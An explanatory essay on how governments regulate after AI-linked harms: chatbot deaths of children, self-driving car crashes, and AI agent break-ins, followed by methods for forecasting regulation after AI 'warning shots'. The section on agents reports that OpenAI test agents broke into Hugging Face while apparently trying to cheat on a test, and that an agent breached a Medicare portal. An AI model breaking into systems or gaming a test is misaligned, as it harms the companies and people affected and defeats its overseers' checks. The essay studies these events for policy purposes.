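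Companies that expect a law anyway have good reason to help write it, especially while dozens of families are suing. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have tried to word state rules so that some of their main products are exempt. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, complained that the industry had killed or weakened chatbot bills "in state after state" that year. The group is not neutral, but California and New York are clearly the successes, and counting only the laws passed leaves out the states where similar deaths led to none.

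New York's legislature passed its second law unanimously in June 2026, over opposition from technology and business groups. One sponsor, Alex Bores, said lawmakers had to prevent deaths like Raine's, Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The law bans a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to children, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. The state's attorney general can ask a court to shut down a chatbot that breaks the law. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes an analyst who doubts that anyone can draw an exact line between ordinary friendliness and banned behaviour.

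The event with the most deaths, by contrast, led first to a voluntary change by a company. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over violent posts but had not told the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company and threatened it with legislation, and OpenAI promised to report such users more readily. The voluntary change may have come first because OpenAI could make it at once.

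### Self-driving cars

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, in a year when human drivers killed more than 6,000 pedestrians in the United States. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

Federal investigators took twenty months to explain the crash. The backup driver had been looking at her phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight.

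The first binding federal response came in June 2021, thirty-nine months after Herzberg's death. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving or driver-assistance systems, the most serious ones within a day. Her death was probably not the main reason, since the agency was also investigating Tesla crashes that had killed ten people, and a new administration had replaced one that preferred voluntary guidance. The order set no standard for how well a car must drive, and it needed no new law because the agency already had the power to issue it. A bill to let companies deploy far more self-driving cars had passed the House in 2017 but stalled in the Senate, where Herzberg's death gave sceptics another argument against it.

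An injury in 2023 brought a much stronger response. On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet. She survived. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits twenty-two days later.

The department could act that fast because Cruise needed its permission to operate. NHTSA does not license cars before they go on the road, so it had no permit to withdraw. Officials said Cruise did not show them the footage of the dragging at first, which the company disputed. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of reports that the 2021 order required. As with General Motors' investigation of Ralph Nader, a company's conduct probably added to the penalty for a danger that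 officials already knew about.

New laws came more slowly and were milder. In September 2024, California passed a law that lets police send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule.

### Agents that broke into computer systems

In July 2026 OpenAI launched about 10,000 AI agents to test how well they could hack. Some 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody was hurt. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to Senate testimony that Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

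By July 23 members of the House had unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. On September 10 Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal then pressed for a vote on a federal programme to evaluate AI systems, which they had first proposed in 2025, before the break-in.

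Senators were concerned about more than the break-in. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links their new activity mainly to current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who had warned that month about the companies' products. The article also explains why little came of this activity. The Speaker of the House indicated that the House would do nothing about AI before its election recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

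Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Hawley argued that a company whose AI causes damage should pay for it, and a law professor proposed strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the company had been careless. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Several senators worried that restrictions would help China. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely.

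States turned to the courts instead. On October 14 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to users, but they also cited the break-in. On November 16 California filed its own lawsuit, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Lawsuits can lead to fines or court orders, but they apply existing law to one company. On November 19, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety, which can promote bills but cannot pass them. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes its founders on the need to understand the risks.

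By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. But less than five months had passed since the break-in, which is too soon to count it among the events that led to no law. Congress took thirteen months to pass the coal mine act after the Farmington explosion.

Australia had a similar incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister said that the direct effects were minor but called the breach "completely unacceptable". By November his government was planning tougher AI rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Any lag counted from June will include about three months in which the government did not know about the breach.

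### Why state laws for children came first

| | Chatbots | Self-driving cars | Break-ins by agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victims | People who died, including several children | Herzberg, the woman in San Francisco, and people killed in Tesla crashes | A company and a government portal |
| Attribution | Families' allegations, which OpenAI disputes | Findings by official investigators in the Uber case | OpenAI's own admission |
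| Who acted | State legislatures | State officials, then a federal agency | State attorneys general, congressional committees |
| Strongest binding rule by December 2026 | Age checks, audits and bans on some features | Suspended permits, compulsory crash reports | No new statute in the US |

Governments did not regulate more strictly where the proof was stronger. OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but Congress passed no legislation. No court has found that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, yet California and New York now regulate how a chatbot may talk to a child. Suicide usually has several causes, so a death is normally as hard to attribute as a case of bronchitis in the London smog. In this case, reporters and legislators could read the chat transcripts, which may have been persuasive enough without a verdict.

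Whether an AI law passes seems to depend more on the level of government than on the kind of victim. Raine's parents and Garcia testified in the Senate in September 2025. That month the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from companion chatbots, but the order only required information. Congress passed no chatbot law over the next fourteen months. During the same period California passed two, as well as SB 53 on the most powerful AI models, which was not a response to any deaths.

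A bill can fail at more points in Congress than in a state legislature. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the Speaker can keep one off the House floor. A bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had already stalled repeatedly, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Trump also opposed state regulation of AI, and his executive order of December 2025 called for a federal law to override many state AI laws. The proposed law would have left state child safety laws in place, which made child safety one of the subjects states could regulate with the least risk of being overridden.

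Victims probably matter more to how strong a rule is. Bereaved parents campaigned for stricter bills, with lawyers and with their children's names and photographs. No similar group campaigned over the Hugging Face incident. Companies could also accept age checks for companion chatbots without slowing their most advanced research, and the argument about competition with China is weak against a rule to stop chatbots from flattering children.

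### An older campaign against social media

These laws may owe less to AI deaths than to an existing campaign against social media companies. Families, school districts and states had been suing those companies for years, and Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* describes the cases against OpenAI as similar litigation that was just beginning. According to KION, the same lawyer from the Social Media Victims Law Center represented Garcia and the plaintiffs in the four other cases that Character.AI settled. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) find in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the eight states' claims echo those that Meta had settled in August.

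Legislation on chatbots and social media overlaps just as much. Newsom signed SB 243 alongside a law requiring mental health warnings on social media, the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan (2025) announced. He signed Adam's Law with a dozen other bills to protect children from technology, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). Eichen and Leong explain that, for chatbots used in a web browser, Adam's Law takes its standard for checking a user's age from California's 2024 social media law. Senator Padilla said he wanted to prevent a repeat of "the social media disaster".

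The earlier campaign over social media is probably the main reason the chatbot laws came so fast. Facebook opened to anyone over 13 in 2006, and California did not restrict addictive feeds until 2024. The state passed SB 243, its chatbot law, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Legislators, advocates and lawyers who had spent years on social media could move straight to chatbots.

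The deaths still shaped what the laws require. New York's first law and SB 243 are largely about how a chatbot should respond to someone who is suicidal, which a copy of a social media law would not have covered in such detail. Both laws also protect adults. The stricter duties that came in 2026 cover only children, although about four in five of the people whose deaths had been linked to chatbots by then were adults.

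## Forecasting how AI rules would follow AI deaths

Within three years of Sewell Setzer's death, California and New York had passed four chatbot laws and Congress had passed none. Someone who predicted that "AI deaths will lead to regulation" could have claimed to be right about the states but would have been wrong about Congress. A checkable forecast has to specify the event, the jurisdiction, the rule and the deadline.

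### Writing a question with a clear answer

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck 2026) lists five things that a forecast of an AI disaster should specify: the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place, and how much AI must have contributed to the outcome. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future model without extra safeguards against biological weapons. Forecasters estimate the chance that an incident would then kill at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

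A forecast about regulation also has to define what counts as a rule. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI* counted only a federal statute that explicitly mentioned AI and created binding requirements before 2026. Executive orders and research funding did not count. The final forecast was 1 percent, and no such law passed. Manifold's market *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers 2026 and includes executive orders, but only counts measures that impose safety requirements based on a model's general capabilities. The market's probability was 37 percent in January 2026, although hardly anyone had traded on it.

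The wording of a forecasting question can determine whether an event counts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

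The choice of jurisdiction matters just as much. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models. A question about whether "an American law" will follow the next disaster would need to exclude these existing laws.

### Choosing comparison cases

The next step is to find how often similar events led to a similar rule. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve examples from nuclear power, medical research and other fields, and gives the harm and result of each. Some change in rules or practice followed ten of them. The exceptions are the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which led to no significant change in policy, and extreme weather, whose effect on climate policy is unclear. Ten out of twelve is far too high to use as a starting estimate, because AI Impacts was looking for events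 that had influenced policy.

A better method is to examine every event of one kind in one jurisdiction. Gowrisankaran and colleagues' study of American coal mines covered five disasters between 2000 and 2014.

| Disaster | Deaths | Federal mine safety law within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brookwood, Alabama, 2001 | 13 | No |
| Sago, West Virginia, 2006 | 12 | Yes, the MINER Act |
| Darby, Kentucky, 2006 | 5 | Yes, the same act |
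| Crandall Canyon, Utah, 2007 | 9 | No, though a bill passed the House |
| Upper Big Branch, West Virginia, 2010 | 29 | No |

A law followed two of the five cases, or 40 percent. The Brookwood explosion killed one more person than Sago but happened twelve days after the attacks of September 11, when other news was unlikely to get much attention. With so few cases, the 40 percent figure would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent even if the cases were independent, which the two in 2006 were not.

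A forecaster then has to adjust for the differences between coal mines and AI. After a mine explosion, it is clear which industry was involved. Congress also already had a mining act to amend and an agency to enforce the changes. Both differences suggest a figure below 40 percent for a federal AI law. Industry opposition is harder to judge, because AI companies have fought some bills and helped write others, whereas the mining industry's trade association supported the MINER Act.

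### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI agent that helps run a power grid makes an error that causes a blackout during a heat wave, and 60 people die. The forecast is the probability that Congress enacts, within twelve months, binding safety requirements for the developers of the most capable models. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

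| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Investigators or the company publicly attribute the blackout to the AI agent | 60% |
| The blackout remains a leading national story for a month | 50% |
| A suitable bill is ready | 70% |
| Congress enacts it within twelve months of the blackout | 30% |

The probability that all four happen is:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063

Congress could also pass a law even if at least one of the first three steps failed. The chance of such a failure is 79 percent. If the chance of a law in that case is 2 percent, this adds about 1.6 percentage points, for a total of 8 percent.

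Suppose instead that the blackout kills 600 people and that several other parts of the grid fail at the same time. The chance of sustained coverage rises to 90 percent and the chance of enactment to 40 percent, but because of the other failures, the chance that anyone establishes the AI agent's role is only 10 percent. The next table compares this case with the original one and the two other combinations.

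| Deaths | Chance of a law if attribution is 60% likely | Chance of a law if attribution is 10% likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 8% | 3% |
| 600 | 16% | 4% |

A tenfold increase in deaths doubles the chance of a law when attribution is likely, but adds only about one percentage point when attribution is doubtful. The larger blackout would match the original 8 percent if the chance of attribution were about 25 percent. If opposition cut the chance of enactment after the smaller blackout from 30 to 10 percent, the total chance would fall from 8 to 4 percent.

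A larger disaster would probably get a more thorough investigation, so 10 percent may be too low for one that killed 600 people. But a high death toll does not guarantee an answer. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, which has killed millions of people.

This method can also make almost anything look unlikely, because each extra step lowers the overall probability. The usual mistake is to forget that the steps are linked. A blackout that officials blame on AI will get more coverage than an ordinary blackout, so the second figure should be higher than the average for blackouts of that size. The steps can also happen in a different order or not at all, as happened with the chatbot laws in California and New York.

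### Published forecasts

Few people have published forecasts of how governments would respond to an AI disaster. The closest match comes from a 2023 workshop run by the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that participants saw a 30 percent chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI models by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. They thought a catastrophe could win support for proposals that had seemed politically impossible.

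Only about five or six people answered each question. To count as a moderate catastrophe, an event had to prompt a public statement of concern from a senior official, such as a head of state or cabinet member, in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but there was no minimum number of deaths. Because the definition already included high-level political attention, the jump from 10 to 30 percent probably overstates the effect of the harm itself.

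Participants in the same workshop estimated a 15 percent chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting five months later, without a catastrophe happening first, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and 35 percent among the general public. If such an event does happen, experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert figures gives about a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031.

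The experts also gave a 50 percent chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. If these forecasts are consistent, at least two-thirds of that probability must come from futures in which no such disaster has happened by then. Median answers to separate questions may not be exactly consistent, but these experts evidently did not think that governments would wait for 50 deaths.

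Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is a question about whether the policy response would be "insufficient". By March 2025, 23 forecasters had put the probability of an insufficient response at 75 percent. This figure does not show how likely they thought a new law was, because someone could expect strict laws and still consider them insufficient.

Forecasts from small groups can also be inconsistent. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that Manifold's traders once gave a 55 percent chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029, and a 56 percent chance that one would kill at least 10,000. The second probability should not be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

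### The case for preparing for warning shots

People who expect warning shots to help argue that the risks of advanced AI seem abstract until something goes wrong. An incident could make them concrete for voters and politicians at the same time, and give a stalled bill a chance to pass. Kingdon called this kind of opening a policy window, and people who already have a bill ready benefit from it.

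US lawmakers were preparing several proposals in the autumn of 2026. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks on a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a draft House bill to make it easier to sue developers and a senior Senate Democrat's framework for catastrophic risks. Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wanted Congress to act before something "horrifying" happened. Talks and frameworks are further from becoming law than a bill that has already passed one chamber, as the steamboat bill had in 1838.

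Governments can also prepare to learn from incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that, before releasing a model, developers decide which events count as incidents. They would report any that occurred to a government agency, which would contain the threat and use what it learned to improve defences.

Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, argues that incidents have long shaped the regulation of complex technologies because they reveal information that is otherwise hard to get. Engineers cannot foresee every way such technologies fail, and companies often keep the details secret. In Lupo's main examples, cars and aviation, investigators' findings led to stricter rules and better training. Lupo therefore wants governments to collect data on AI incidents and write rules they can revise as they learn more.

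Lupo examined three public databases of AI incidents, all of which depend on media coverage. Such databases will miss deaths that journalists don't report, and journalists rarely report dispersed deaths. A government that relied on these databases would underestimate dispersed harms, which are already the hardest to see.

AI incidents may also teach engineers less than other accidents do. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them with the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA understood the spacecraft well enough to find the fire's probable cause and redesign the craft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. Regulators can still learn a lot without that knowledge,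 as the investigation of Uber's fatal crash in 2018 showed.

### Why a warning shot might fail

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is callous to hope for a warning shot and a mistake to rely on one. They argue that people will recognise an event as a warning only if they already understand the danger. Suppose an AI system running intensive care equipment kills several thousand patients in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the common cause, journalists have moved on to other stories and many people have accepted another explanation.

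The Firestone case partly counters this objection, since Congress acted quickly and people could understand the danger without a theory of how tyres fail. Congress could similarly respond to the hospital deaths by regulating medical AI. But those deaths alone would not show that a more capable system might escape human control. The campaigners' objection is therefore much stronger for rules about future risks than for rules to prevent a repeat of the same accident.

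In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) proposed more specific criteria for a successful warning shot. Among other things, the event must be sudden and unexpected, people must attribute it to AI, and it must cause a backlash against AI development. The researchers doubted that the usual candidates would meet all the criteria.

A pandemic started with AI's help would be sudden and terrible, but the virus might carry no sign of how its maker designed it. Governments might also decide they needed more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to link to AI, but people have become used to cyberattacks, and companies could argue that better AI is the best defence. Impressive military uses of AI might make governments want more of it.

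These criteria are demanding because the researchers want governments to stop developing the most advanced AI. A law on reporting incidents or testing hospital software would not need a general backlash. It is also unclear how surprising an event should be, since the pause campaigners want people to know in advance what a disaster would mean, while the 2026 criteria require the event to be unexpected. The two are compatible if people understand the danger but are surprised by how soon it appears or how severe it is.

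Attribution does not have to be accurate to affect policy. AI Impacts notes that opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither involved genetically modified crops, and Dolly harmed nobody. National bans followed, although other causes may have contributed. Preparation helps people use a crisis, but they may still use it badly. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives a more worrying example, the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Iraq's government was largely unrelated to the attacks, but some officials had already wanted to overthrow it.

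### Agreements between countries

An international agreement is harder to get than a national law. Comparisons of past crises suggest that five conditions help: an existing international body, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a ready solution. Chernobyl met all five well enough to produce two treaties within months.

COVID-19 met some of these conditions. The World Health Organization already existed and the harm was global, but governments disagreed about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. In December 2021 they agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States, and it has no direct means of enforcement.

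AI currently lacks several of these conditions. No international body has both technical expertise on AI and the standing to draft a treaty quickly, and the United States and China are competing. But software failures can easily spread across borders. The conditions overlap and come from a handful of well-known cases, so they are more useful as a checklist than for calculating odds. The ozone agreement also shows that countries can agree on rules before the cause of a harm is certain.

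### Acting before anyone has died

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will cause. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is a good example, and Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that it would follow this pattern.

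Some people think governments do not yet know enough to impose strict AI rules. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) describes one version of this argument, that there are no statistics on the kinds of catastrophe researchers predict because nobody has seen one. Governments that write rules too early may also miss what turns out to matter. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models later, as systems like ChatGPT became important.

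Waiting for a crisis does not guarantee better rules. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, finds that responses range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain in the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, that they mostly chose crises that had led to some regulatory change, because they were studying how rules change rather than how often. The book is therefore stronger evidence that rules made after crises vary in quality than that crises usually lead to new rules. American steamboat laws also varied in quality, from the weak act of 1838 to the much more effective act of 1852.

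Balleisen and colleagues also point out that some rules, such as the American programme of 1990 to reduce acid rain, come without a crisis. By then, scientists had been measuring the damage for years. Governments that regulate AI in advance must rely much more on predictions.

The argument for acting early is strongest if the first disaster could be enormous. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Such an outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that a superintelligent AI would leave no chance to learn from a first failure, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system. Developers could then blame the disaster on the system's weakness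 and argue for more capable AI. Even readers who doubt their account of superintelligence can accept that accidents lead to reform only if enough people and institutions survive them.

Fast progress might also mean that by the time a rule passes, it addresses systems that nobody uses any more. Suppose some dangerous capability doubles every six months. It would grow more than fourfold in the thirteen months that the coal mine act took after Farmington, and more than a hundredfold in the forty-three months that the Clean Air Act took after the London fog. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time for policy to adapt. The restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows that governments can sometimes act quickly, but officials used export controls that already existed.

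Recognising a danger in advance may not be enough either. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) gives the example of gene editing. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet create genetically modified babies, but no binding rule prohibited it. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had done it, and China made it a crime only afterwards.

Abaluck proposes a compromise between regulating now and waiting for harm. Independent AI models would examine developers' code and research and regularly estimate the probability of specific disasters. Under a rule adopted in advance, the government would pause further development if an estimate rose above a set level, until the estimate fell back below it.

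The estimates would be hard to check, because the disasters that matter most have never happened. Abaluck suggests testing the models on more frequent events, such as smaller security failures. In June 2026 the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public but not as well as superforecasters, though they were improving. Abaluck would supplement them with human forecasts. He leaves open what probability should trigger a pause. Congress would have to give the government this power before a disaster, so someone would still have to persuade legislators to act without one.
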